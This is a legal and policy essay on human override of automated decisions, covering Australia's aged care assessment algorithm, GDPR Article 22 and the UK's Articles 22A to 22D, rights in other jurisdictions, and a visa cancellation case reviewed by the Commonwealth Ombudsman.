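Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reported that by mid-2026 Ageing Australia, which represents providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. Providers see many clients and are well placed to notice bad results, but they also earn more when clients have more funding. And 150 examples can't show how common the problem is in a system that handles hundreds of thousands of assessments.

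*Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, a statement by The Nationals, one of the parties behind the override bill, reports that requests for review rose nearly six-fold in a single year. An increase that large is hard to dismiss, but some of it could have come from a lot of bad publicity and the fact that the program and its levels were new. These would prompt people to ask for a review even if the algorithm were no worse than the old method.

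The outcomes of those reviews are more informative. Aged Care Guide gives these figures:

| Outcome of review | Number | Share of the 541 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer affirmed the decision | 92 | 17% |
| Reviewer varied the decision or set it aside | 132 | 24% |
| Applicant withdrew | 215 | 40% |
| Applicant had no legal standing | 102 | 19% |

Reviewers reached a result on the merits in only 224 cases, and they changed the decision in 132 of them (59%). That rate is high, but it isn't the IAT's error rate, because people who ask for a review mostly have a reason to think the result was wrong. The withdrawals are harder to interpret because some applicants may have got what they wanted through a new assessment, while others may have been too ill or tired to go on. The 102 people without standing probably include some who asked on behalf of a relative without the formal authority to do so, a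 common difficulty in aged care.

Even the 132 changed decisions don't show that the algorithm was at fault. If reviewers can only enter new information into the same tool, as Chaney's policy paper describes, the result changed because the answers did. Some of the 92 affirmed decisions may have left people at the wrong level even though their answers were right.

Another reason to doubt the tool, Open Forum points out, is that each of its 11 component tools has its own error rate and the errors compound. If each one gave the right score 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right in only 57% of assessments. This somewhat exaggerates the problem, since many small errors won't move a person to another funding level and some will cancel out. More seriously, Open Forum says that no studies have measured how well integrated assessments predict the services people go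 on to use or what happens to them. It adds that the algorithm may systematically give people less funding than experts would.

Some of the most alarming figures in the debate are from before 1 November 2025, so the loss of the override didn't cause them. The petition cites a finding by the ABC television program *Four Corners* that more than 4,800 people died in 2024–25 while waiting for care they had already been assessed as needing. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals. Both figures show that the system had too little capacity, which makes a wrong priority category more dangerous.

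The Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026 and published the report on 26 October. According to EconoTimes, the report found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong one, which is still unknown. The most authoritative criticism of the IAT therefore concerns how the department ran and explained it.

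Aged Care Guide reports that Peter Willcocks, who sits on a panel that advises the government on aged care, has likened the IAT to Robodebt. In both cases staff lost the ability to correct a computer, but the comparison is weaker on legal grounds. Robodebt's averaged debts had no proper legal basis, whereas the law appears to require aged care assessors to accept the IAT's result.

### The government's case for a fixed result

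The department's argument starts from limited funding. If the total for home care is fixed, a higher level of support for one person means less money or a longer wait for someone else. The department therefore regards standardisation as a way to share support consistently and equitably.

This argument is better than the government's critics tend to admit. Two women in neighbouring suburbs might have the same conditions and the same difficulties at home. One has a generous assessor and a daughter who is a nurse and knows what to ask for. The other has a strict assessor and nobody with her. If assessors can adjust results freely, the first woman may end up two levels higher, and the second will never find out. A fixed calculation treats them alike and protects assessors from pressure by families and providers.

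In its response to the Ombudsman, the department also pointed to its testing, citing 22,000 live trials of the IAT's questions in 2023. It then used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to inform changes to the classification algorithm, which sets the funding level. *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, The Medical Republic's openly hostile account of the department's position, reports that the department has attributed wrong results to what assessors enter. If that is the cause, better training and a fresh assessment would fix the results without an override.

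The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. According to The Nationals' statement, officials had already confirmed at Senate estimates that the algorithm now in use had no live trial before the rollout.

The two accounts are compatible. A trial of the questions can show that assessors understand them and that two assessors get similar answers from the same person. Data from 200,000 assessments can help the department set the boundaries between levels. But neither exercise shows whether the final algorithm puts people at the level they need. To test that, the department would have to run the finished version on a sample of applicants, have clinicians assess the same people without seeing the result, and compare the two.

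Another problem with relying on the 2024–25 assessments is that, at least by the end of that period, the official guidance allowed assessors to adjust the tool's results. The assessments are therefore weak evidence that the tool is safe when assessors can't correct it.

The consistency argument is also limited because an algorithm that underrates everyone with a rare, fast-moving disease is still consistent. Consistency matters because people with equal needs ought to get equal support, which depends on measuring need accurately. Whether assessors would measure it more accurately than the algorithm is a separate empirical question, and the government can't settle it by pointing out that assessors vary.

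People outside the department have had little chance to check the algorithm. The Ombudsman said that, without more transparency, the IAT was a "technological black box", and found that the department had not complied with the Robodebt Royal Commission's two recommendations on automation. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the Ombudsman's report came out. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to work out people's results. That is a sensible test for any operator, because if an independent expert with a person's answers can't work out the level, the person can't tell whether to complain about the answers or the scoring.

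### The three proposed grounds

The government resisted an override for the first half of 2026. In February, independent MP Monique Ryan asked Rae in Parliament whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). In June the government was conducting a rapid review of how the system sets priorities, but The Weekly SOURCE (2026) confirmed that it would not cover human oversight.

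That month Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health and aged care spokesperson, brought forward the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026. The Greens and Pocock co-sponsored it, and it passed the Senate on 2 July despite the government's opposition, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). Aged Care Insite reports that the bill would let a qualified assessor overturn a result if they believe the IAT has understated a person's care needs or priority level.

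Rae promised that the government would develop its own mechanism for contested decisions and consult on it over the winter (Egan, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, 2026). The opposition answered that only legislation could guarantee a human review. Chaney later said the government's fix covered only results that are "clearly incorrect". By October the government was describing a review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to begin in January 2027.

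In October, the Ombudsman recommended going further, with legislation that would let an assessment delegate substitute a new decision if the outcome is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The delegate is the person with legal authority to make the formal decision after an assessment. The department "noted" this recommendation, which in government usage falls short of accepting it, and pointed to its narrower process for escalating complex cases.

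An invented applicant, Joan, shows how much these grounds differ. She is 84, lives alone and has Parkinson's disease. Her assessor records every answer accurately. The IAT applies its scoring exactly as written and puts her at level 3, worth about A$22,000 a year at the program's launch. But the assessor has watched her freeze in a doorway, knows she has fallen twice since winter, and thinks she needs level 5, worth about A$39,700.

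Under the Senate's bill, the assessor could move Joan to level 5 because they believe the tool has underrated her needs. Nobody would have to prove a fault in the program or show that Joan's case is unusual.

She would probably fail the "clearly incorrect" test. Her answers are accurate and the program followed its rules, so the only problem is the level itself, and clinicians could disagree about that. A second assessor might prefer level 4. An official could agree that level 5 suits her better and still be unable to call level 3 clearly incorrect. The ground works best for obvious errors, such as a mistyped answer, but a fresh assessment can already correct many of those.

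A route for exceptional circumstances might be no better for Joan. Parkinson's disease and falls are common among people who apply for aged care, so an official could reasonably find nothing exceptional about her. If exceptional means rare, the route would also help less the more people the algorithm underrates. One underrated person with Parkinson's may look exceptional, but if there are thousands, each case looks ordinary. The government could avoid this by defining an exceptional circumstance to include any large gap between the result and the assessor's clinical judgement.

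Joan should succeed under the Ombudsman's recommendation, because level 3 would not give her enough help to be safe, which is a good reason to call it clinically inappropriate. But the outcome depends on the delegate. If the delegate is not the assessor and has only the file to go on, the assessor has to write down what happened in the doorway.

Suppose the IAT had instead put Joan at level 7, and the assessor still thought level 5 was right. The Senate's bill would not apply, because the tool would not have underrated her. The Ombudsman's wording, "clinically inappropriate", could cover a result that is too generous, so it might let a delegate reduce her funding. A drafter who doesn't want that should state that an override cannot reduce funding.

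| | Senate's bill | Government's route | Ombudsman's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Assessor believes the tool underrated need or priority | "Clearly incorrect", later exceptional circumstances | Clinically inappropriate, or not in the person's best interests |
| Joan at level 3, assessor favours level 5 | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if the delegate agrees |
| Joan at level 7, assessor favours level 5 | No | Doubtful | Possibly, as clinically inappropriate |
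| Status in early December 2026 | Passed the Senate, not law | Expected in January 2027 | Noted by the department, not law |

The "best interests" part of the Ombudsman's ground is the hardest to defend against the government's argument about money. More funding is in almost any frail person's interests, so a literal reading could justify an increase for nearly everyone. But this part can also protect people whose needs are about to change. If Joan's sister does most of the caring and is about to go into hospital, the tool may have rated Joan's needs correctly for today and still produced a result that will harm her next month. A drafter could keep that protection and limit the cost by requiring the delegate to identify a specific harm the automated result would cause.

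"Clinically inappropriate" seems the best ground for overriding this system. It directs the official to the person's condition, it covers a lawful result that doesn't suit the person, and an auditor can compare the written reasons with the medical evidence. The Senate's version would be quicker for Joan because the person who met her could act at once. But a ground based on the assessor's belief gives an auditor little to check, and it would bring back some of the variation between assessors that worries the department. Requiring reasons and publishing how often each assessment organisation overrides the tool would partly address these problems.

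### The position in December 2026

The Senate's bill is not in force because it still needs to pass the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority. The petition accuses the government of blocking it there. In August the Senate went further and agreed to a motion demanding that the government abolish the IAT, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor humiliation* (2026). The motion expresses the Senate's view but doesn't change the law, and the tool remains in use.

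Pressure continued in the Senate committee inquiry into Support at Home. *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission from the Inspector-General of Aged Care, who monitors the aged care system, had argued for a "preventive reset" of the program. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reported that in late November the committee recommended that clinicians be able to override the assessment algorithms, and that the government review what older people pay towards their services. Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026), a short commentary by a doctor, describes this interim report as calling for immediate legislative change. It also makes the fair point that an override would not fix the scoring that produced the wrong results.

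The government has announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, with a report due in the first half of 2027. The exceptional-circumstances route should start before then, in January, so the government will have decided on what ground results can be corrected before it receives the review's findings. If the review finds that the algorithm regularly underrates people with a common condition, the new route may exclude them because their circumstances are not exceptional.

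## Giving the affected person a way to demand a human decision

The overrides proposed for aged care would all depend on an assessor or official choosing to act. Data protection law instead lets the affected person ask the operator for human intervention. Article 22 of the GDPR, which provides this right, has applied across the EU since May 2018. The United Kingdom kept a copy when it left the EU and replaced it with a more permissive version in February 2026.

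Under both laws, the affected person has to settle three questions before anyone has to give them a human decision: whether a computer made the original decision, whether its effect was serious enough, and whether the operator was allowed to automate it. What the human must do, and by when, matters only after those questions are settled.

### Did a computer make the decision?

Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes 2017 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities that require meaningful human involvement, "not a token review". An operator therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by having a clerk approve every score.

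The rule is harder to apply when one company produces a score and another acts on it, as in SCHUFA, a case named after Germany's main credit agency. A lender turned down an applicant with a poor SCHUFA score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline and said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in December 2023 that a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency that can explain the score would owe the applicant nothing under Article 22 of the GDPR, and the lender that bought it often can't explain it. The court didn't define how heavily a lender must rely on the score. A lender that refuses nearly everyone below a cut-off clearly meets the test, while one that weighs the score against income, savings and a conversation with the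 applicant probably doesn't.

The UK has put the regulators' test into statute. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision, but the Act doesn't define "meaningful".

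The data protection regulator has tried to fill that gap. It was called the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) until 30 September 2026, when the Information Commission took over its functions, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), a government announcement. Its draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), uses ADM for automated decision-making and expects the human to:

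- review the decision before it applies to the person, while a different result is still possible
- have the discretion and authority to alter it
- understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

A human has to be involved in the decision about each person. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked cases have had no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count either. Australia's aged care assessors would fail this test because their role would count as data entry, however skilled their interviews.

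In one example, a manager who reviews the clocking-in records before issuing a lateness warning meets the draft's requirement, even though a machine flagged the employee. The draft allows automated evidence as long as a person actually decides what to do about it.

Operators often fail to recognize that their decisions are solely automated. Chambers, a legal directory, reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. In *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the resulting report, the regulator found that most described their tools as decision support, but the evidence indicated that they were making solely automated decisions in practice.

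In an ICO case study, a tool rates each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager is trained to review every score. Faced with many applications, the manager reads the green candidates carefully, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked to reject each candidate.

Evidence from thirty employers can't show how common this is across the economy. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 human resources and talent professionals by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. But the case study is convincing without a percentage, because anyone who has had to shortlist from 400 applications will recognise the manager's behaviour.

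It also exposes a weakness in the approach. Both candidates applied for the same job and only the green candidate got a human decision, but neither can tell which treatment they got. An employer that believes its managers decide every case will not tell the red candidate about any right to a human decision, so the person who most needs the right is the least likely to hear of it. A drafter could avoid this by giving the right to anyone whose result depended substantially on a system's output, so that nobody has to prove what the manager did with the file.

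The ICO's draft also narrows the word "decision" to cases where a system evaluates or analyses personal information. This excludes systems that simply apply a rule a human has already set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. The exclusion is harmless for payment cards, but Robodebt's averaging was also a simple rule set by humans, and an agency running something similar could argue that its program never decided anything. The draft lists benefit refusals and tax assessments among decisions with legal effects, so the ICO probably doesn't intend this result, but the final version should rule it out expressly.

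Ministers could change the boundary too. Article 22D lets the Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. Section 80 already applies a weaker test to the intelligence services. It treats a process as entirely automated only if no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision, so an opportunity that nobody ever uses would be enough to take the process outside that definition.

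### Was the effect serious enough?

Both laws cover decisions that have a legal effect, such as refusing a benefit or cancelling a contract, or a "similarly significant" effect. The GDPR's introductory text illustrates the second kind with the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

For less obvious cases, the ICO's draft guidance is to consider the effects on the person, including on their finances, job, health, education, housing and reputation. Freezing a bank account over suspected fraud can qualify. A streaming service's recommendations usually don't, but an online game's profiling of children to keep them playing probably does.

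A decision that is trivial for most people can be serious for a few. For example, a A$50 change in a monthly bill can matter a great deal to someone with no savings. The ICO tells operators to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they are confident they can separate the two groups. This is sensible because operators would need a lot of intrusive information to separate them well.

Under Article 22C of the UK law, a person can ask for a human even if the decision's effect on them isn't bad. For example, someone who receives a benefit but thinks the amount is too low can ask. The UK's separate rules for police and other law enforcement bodies cover only adverse effects.

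### Was the operator allowed to automate it?

The EU and the UK now differ most on this question. Under the GDPR, an operator may make a significant decision by computer alone only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, also need either explicit consent or a ground of substantial public interest.

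The EU's regulators read Article 22 as a prohibition on such decisions, and the Court of Justice took the same view in SCHUFA. Unless an exception applies, the decision is unlawful even if the affected person never complains. The article's wording, a right "not to be subject to" such decisions, could also be read as applying only when someone objects.

According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority found that Uber had violated the prohibition on such automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about the automation.

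"These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," said the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as quoted in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has stopped the practices and appealed against the fine, and no court has given a final ruling. (The EU's Platform Work Directive has separate rules for people who work through apps.)

The word "first" in Verdier's statement is important because a suspended driver loses income immediately. A right to a human decision a month later would be worth much less than a right to one before the suspension. A prohibition also protects drivers who don't speak the language of the complaints form, or who assume the app must be right.

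Article 22(3) of the GDPR guarantees human intervention only where the operator relies on a contract or consent to automate the decision. If a statute authorises the automation instead, it must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not specify what they are. The GDPR's introductory text says they should include human intervention, but that text isn't binding by itself. Someone refused a benefit by a government computer may therefore have to look for the right in national law.

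#### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission wants to rewrite this part of Article 22. Its Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 package of changes to EU digital law, aims to cut business compliance costs (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The proposed text no longer refers to a right not to be subject to automated decisions. It instead allows an operator to make such decisions only in the three existing situations.

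The Commission's proposal would also change the contract exception so that it applies even if a human could have made the decision. At present, a lender must show that automation is necessary for the loan contract, and a critic can object that banks lent money for centuries without it. That objection would fail under the proposed wording. The safeguards in Article 22(3) would remain, so an applicant could still ask for human intervention afterwards.

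None of this is law, and the existing Article 22 applies until a final text passes and takes effect. Member state governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Council will now enter three-way negotiations with the Parliament and the Commission, and names AI training, cookies and the definition of personal data as its main concerns. Anyone advising on Article 22 should follow its wording through the negotiations.

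#### The UK's more permissive rule

The UK has gone much further. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An operator no longer needs a contract, a statute or consent, and can rely on other legal bases for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. An employer can therefore let software reject candidates without their consent. The old Article 22 still governs decisions made before 5 February 2026.

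Two restrictions remain. A decision that uses sensitive data needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority. An operator also can't rely on "recognised legitimate interests" to automate a significant decision. These are purposes the law approves in advance, so the operator doesn't have to weigh them against the person's interests.

Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* warns businesses that complying with the UK rules will not automatically satisfy the EU ones, and says the Omnibus is unlikely to bring the two into line. For the affected person, the practical loss under the UK rules is the ability to argue, as a worker in the EU can, that a human should have decided in the first place. Unless sensitive data are involved, a UK worker can usually challenge only what happened after the automated decision.

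### What must the human do, and by when?

Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. An older ICO blog post quotes EU guidance that the reviewer must have "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision", so a call centre worker who can only read out the computer's reasons does not qualify.

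Article 22C of the UK law requires operators to have measures that:

- give the person information about the decision
- let the person make representations about it
- let the person obtain human intervention
- let the person contest it.

The ICO's draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Human involvement happens while the operator is making the decision, and if it is meaningful, the affected person has no rights under Article 22C. Human intervention happens at the person's request after an automated decision.

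The reviewer must look at the data the system used and any new evidence from the person, and must be able to change the result. The ICO also wants operators to record what the reviewer did. Spot checks don't satisfy the rule, because the affected person can't control whether their case is in the sample.

The operator must act on a request without undue delay and within a month. It can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several, but it has to explain the extension within the first month. The GDPR sets the same limits for requests under Article 22.

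A month's wait may be fine for someone applying for a credit card but disastrous for someone who needs the money for rent. Neither law expressly suspends the automated decision while a human considers it, so a driver stays off the app and an applicant goes without the benefit. UK ministers could fix this under Article 22D, which lets them add safeguards and set rules about timing. For decisions that cut off someone's income, drafters of a new right should consider at least a shorter deadline and temporary restoration of whatever the person has lost.

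UK law enforcement rules include an exception that requires human reconsideration of an automated decision even if the affected person doesn't request it. A police force can withhold the usual safeguards if, for example, telling the person would prejudice an investigation. The force must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The person may never know about it, but reconsideration without a request would suit many people who don't complain.

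#### An explanation good enough to argue with

A right to contest a decision isn't much use to someone who doesn't know why it was made. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check suggested she might not pay. When she asked the company behind the credit check to explain, it invoked trade secrecy.

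The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. A copy of the formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it. The Court suggested that it might help to explain how different data would have changed the result, for example that one fewer missed payment would have led to approval.

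If the company thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the person's interest in the explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

The right to this explanation comes mainly from Article 15, on access to personal data, rather than Article 22. Applicants who want to challenge a decision would do well to request the explanation and a human decision together, because the explanation can take a month to arrive. In the UK, the ICO says that when operators deliver a decision, they should also explain it and how to challenge it. This is better for the person, who can then decide whether to challenge the decision without waiting a month.

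#### The status of the UK guidance

The ICO published its draft on 31 March 2026, and the consultation closed on 29 May. The regulator expected to finish during the summer. But ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The detailed tests above therefore show how the regulator reads the law, and a court could read it differently.

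A statutory code of practice will have more force than the ICO's draft guidance. According to Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026), regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the ICO to write one. The law firm doesn't expect the code to take effect until 2027. Courts will then have to take it into account in relevant cases. The index page of the draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), confirms that the guidance will inform the code.

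In October, the regulator asked developers, operators and experts for evidence about AI agents, with a deadline of 20 November (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). Operators shouldn't wait to comply with Articles 22A to 22D, which already apply. A breach can lead to a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### What people can demand elsewhere

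Other countries have borrowed from Article 22 without copying it, and small differences in wording lead to very different results for the affected person.

| Regime | What the person can demand | Must a human reconsider? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec, private-sector privacy law, section 12.1 | Reasons, correction of data, and a chance to submit observations | A staff member able to review the decision must be available to receive them | In force since September 2023 |
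| Brazil, data protection law, article 20 | Review of the decision | No | In force since September 2020 |
| China, Personal Information Protection Law, article 24 | An explanation, and refusal of a decision made only by computer | Not expressly | In force since November 2021 |
| South Korea, Personal Information Protection Act, article 37-2 | Refusal or an explanation, with exceptions | Human reprocessing is one possible response | In force since March 2024 |
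| California, automated decision rules | To opt out, or in some cases to appeal to a human | Yes, if the business chooses the appeal route | Approved, with duties from 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado, AI Act as passed in 2024 | Correction of data and an appeal | Yes, if technically feasible | Start postponed to 30 June 2026; check for later changes |
| US federal agencies, memorandum M-25-21 | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate | Yes, where appropriate | Issued April 2025, with a year for agencies to comply |

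Quebec's provision is the clearest example of a right to a hearing. A business must tell people that a computer made a decision by the time it gives them that decision. It must then let them put their case to an employee "in a position to review the decision". The provision doesn't expressly require that employee to decide again, or set a deadline for a reply. But it applies to any decision based exclusively on automated processing, so people don't have to show that the decision affected them significantly.

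Brazilian law gives people a right to have an automated decision reviewed, but it does not require a human reviewer. The original 2018 text required a natural person, but the government removed those words. Congress tried to restore a version of them in 2019, and the president vetoed it. A company can therefore argue that running the data through a second program counts as a review. A second program might catch a temporary technical fault, but it would be a poor remedy for a bad rule that both programs share.

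Whether a right to refuse, as in China and South Korea, is stronger than a right to review depends largely on what happens after the refusal. Refusing a platform's decision to suspend an account could put a seller back in business, but refusing a bank's decision to deny a loan leaves the applicant with no loan and no new decision. South Korea's law partly deals with this by requiring an operator that receives a valid refusal to stop applying the decision or take a step such as having a human process the case again. However, the right to refuse doesn't apply where the operator relied on consent, a contract or specific legal authority, and the article excludes automatic decisions by administrative agencies under a separate public law.

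California's rules apply mostly before a decision is made. Rijo notes that the state's Office of Administrative Law approved them in September 2025 and that the duties on automated decisions begin on 1 January 2027. A business that uses technology to replace human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about jobs or housing, must give notice and let people opt out. It need not offer the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human who understands the system's output and has authority to overturn the result. Many businesses will probably prefer the appeal, since only people unhappy with the result would use it.

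Colorado's 2024 Act also covers systems that are a "substantial factor" in a decision, which is wider than "solely automated" and would probably cover the manager who glances at the red candidates. The legislature postponed the Act before it took effect, so the 2024 wording needs checking against the current statute. M-25-21 is an instruction from the White House budget office to federal agencies about high-impact AI. It is not a statute, so a person probably can't enforce it in court if an agency ignores it, though the agency may have a separate appeal procedure.

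### One refused loan under three laws

Marta applies online for a loan to replace her car. The lender's program refuses her within seconds because a credit agency scored her at 48 and the lender's cut-off is 50. The agency's file lists an old phone bill as unpaid, although she paid it two years ago.

In Germany, Marta can argue that the lender had to involve a human from the start, because automation wasn't necessary for the contract. If that fails, she can demand human intervention from the lender. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the agency's score may also be an automated decision, since the lender relied so heavily on it. She can therefore ask the agency for an explanation as well as a correction, which is useful because the lender's employee may know only that the score was 48.

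In the UK, the loan applicant can't object to the automation, since her case involves no sensitive data. The lender must still tell her about the decision, and the ICO's draft guidance suggests that for a loan this may include the data used, the period they covered and the risk factors. If she asks for a human on 3 March, the lender has until 3 April to act, or early June if the case is complex. The reviewer must look at her receipt for the phone bill and have authority to approve the loan. If the lender's manual forbids employees to approve anyone who scores below 50, the reviewer has no discretion and the review doesn't meet the ICO's test.

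In Quebec, Marta can find out the main factors behind the refusal, have the mistake corrected, and explain the phone bill to an employee who can review the decision. A sensible lender would then reconsider, but the lender arguably complies with section 12.1 even if the employee listens and makes no new decision.

None of the three laws entitles Marta to the loan. In Germany or the UK, she has a right to have a person with the power to approve the loan reconsider her case, but that person can do so properly, accept that she paid the phone bill, and still refuse because her income is too low. That is probably as much as data protection law can offer for a private loan, since a lender may usually choose its customers. A public benefit is different because anyone who meets the legal conditions is entitled to it. An agency's statute should therefore require the reviewer to issue a new decision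 with reasons, and make that decision subject to merits review.

### Is a right to a human decision justified?

The American legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that people should have a right to have a human decide their case. *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) considers reasons that might support one, including accuracy, the person's interest in taking part, and the wish for an explanation. Human officials also fall short in many of these respects. They make mistakes, hold prejudices and give reasons that may not be the real ones. If a program makes fewer errors, replacing it with a person could leave more people worse off. Huq would prefer a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which would direct effort toward testing and improving the system for everybody.

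Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban defend individual challenges in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). They point out that American policy has focused on governing whole systems and has neglected the people affected. In their view, a right to contest can correct errors, respect people's dignity and make automated decisions more legitimate, much as a fair hearing does in court. They also argue that it can work on a large scale in the private sector, where people already dispute credit card charges and copyright takedowns. But it needs detailed rules on matters such as notice and timing, which Article 22 of the GDPR mostly leaves out.

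The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest, because Huq's strongest argument is against handing decisions to humans in general, while Kaminski and Urban want to help people who have a reason to object. If a program decided 10,000 loan applications and got 300 wrong, and loan officers would have got 600 wrong, then giving every applicant a human decision would double the errors.

Suppose a program decides every application and makes 300 errors. Of the 400 people who challenge their results, 200 have been wrongly treated. The challengers bring receipts, medical letters and facts that were never in the file. If reviewers correct 150 errors and introduce 10 new ones, the total number of errors falls from 300 to 160. The reviewers can be worse than the program on an average case and still improve the outcome, because they see unusual cases and have more information. These figures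 are invented, and testing would have to show whether real reviewers do this well.

People also care about more than accuracy. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that members of the British public saw some value in software that filters CVs, but were warier of profiling such as online behavioural assessments. The distinction seems reasonable, because an applicant rejected for lacking a licence can see why and get one, while an applicant rejected for how they moved through a puzzle may want another person to take responsibility for the judgement, even if the puzzle predicts job performance quite well.

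Huq's argument is much harder to answer for people who never challenge a decision. In the example, 100 of the 300 wrongly treated applicants stay silent, and a right to contest does nothing for them. They may well be those with the least time, money or confidence. ICO's draft offers a partial solution, which is that operators should treat regular changes by reviewers as a sign that the system may have a fault. The duty suggested earlier, to find everyone affected by a certified fault, would help them more. If Marta's lender discovers that the agency has recorded thousands of paid phone bills as unpaid, it should find the people affected without waiting for them to complain.

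## Carrying out the reversal and repairing its effects

When a reviewer accepts that Marta paid her phone bill, the lender's refusal still stands. Someone has to replace it, and by then the refusal may have affected records and people the reviewer has never dealt with. A full reversal has eight steps:

1. Identify the legal power to replace the decision.
2. Check that the ground for using the power exists.
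3. Freeze further consequences, such as debt collection.
4. Decide the case afresh.
5. Fix the date from which the new decision runs.
6. Notify the person, with reasons.
7. Correct linked systems.
8. Look for other people affected by the same fault.

In an urgent case the freeze should come first, because a person can lose a job while officials are still working out which section applies.

### The Mr D case

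The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (September 2025) concerns a man known as Mr D, who lived in Australia with his wife and two children. He had applied for a protection visa and held a Bridging Visa A, which let him stay in the meantime. The Department of Home Affairs refused the protection visa, and he applied to a tribunal for merits review. One division set the refusal aside and sent his application back to the department. Three months later another division, which was dealing with his family, found it had no jurisdiction over Mr D because the tribunal had already decided his case.

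The department's records showed that the second division had no jurisdiction, but not why. That entry triggered a rule for people who had not made a proper application for review, although he had made one and won. In October 2023 the system automatically cancelled his bridging visa.

| What the department did | Step that failed | What the Ombudsman recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded the tribunal's finding without its context | Accurate linked records | Review how it records tribunal and court outcomes |
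| Received the tribunal's decision from Mr D's lawyer, but told him to apply for a new visa | Identifying a power, and freezing the consequences | Review why the correction took over two months, and whether the automation has enough safeguards |
| Rejected his first new application, on the false basis that he had no undecided visa application | Checking the facts | Apologise for the unlawful rejection |
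| Rejected his second because nobody had set the cancellation aside | Deciding afresh | Apologise for the unreasonable rejection |
| Granted his third and told him that his status "has been corrected" | Notice with reasons, and repair of the losses | Apologise for the cancellation, explain how to claim compensation, and consider any claim quickly |

Mr D's employer suspended him because of the cancellation, and the family had no income for more than two months. When he complained, the department told him that a decision on an application "cannot be reviewed" and that he should stop making new complaints. It has since agreed to all six of the Ombudsman's recommendations.

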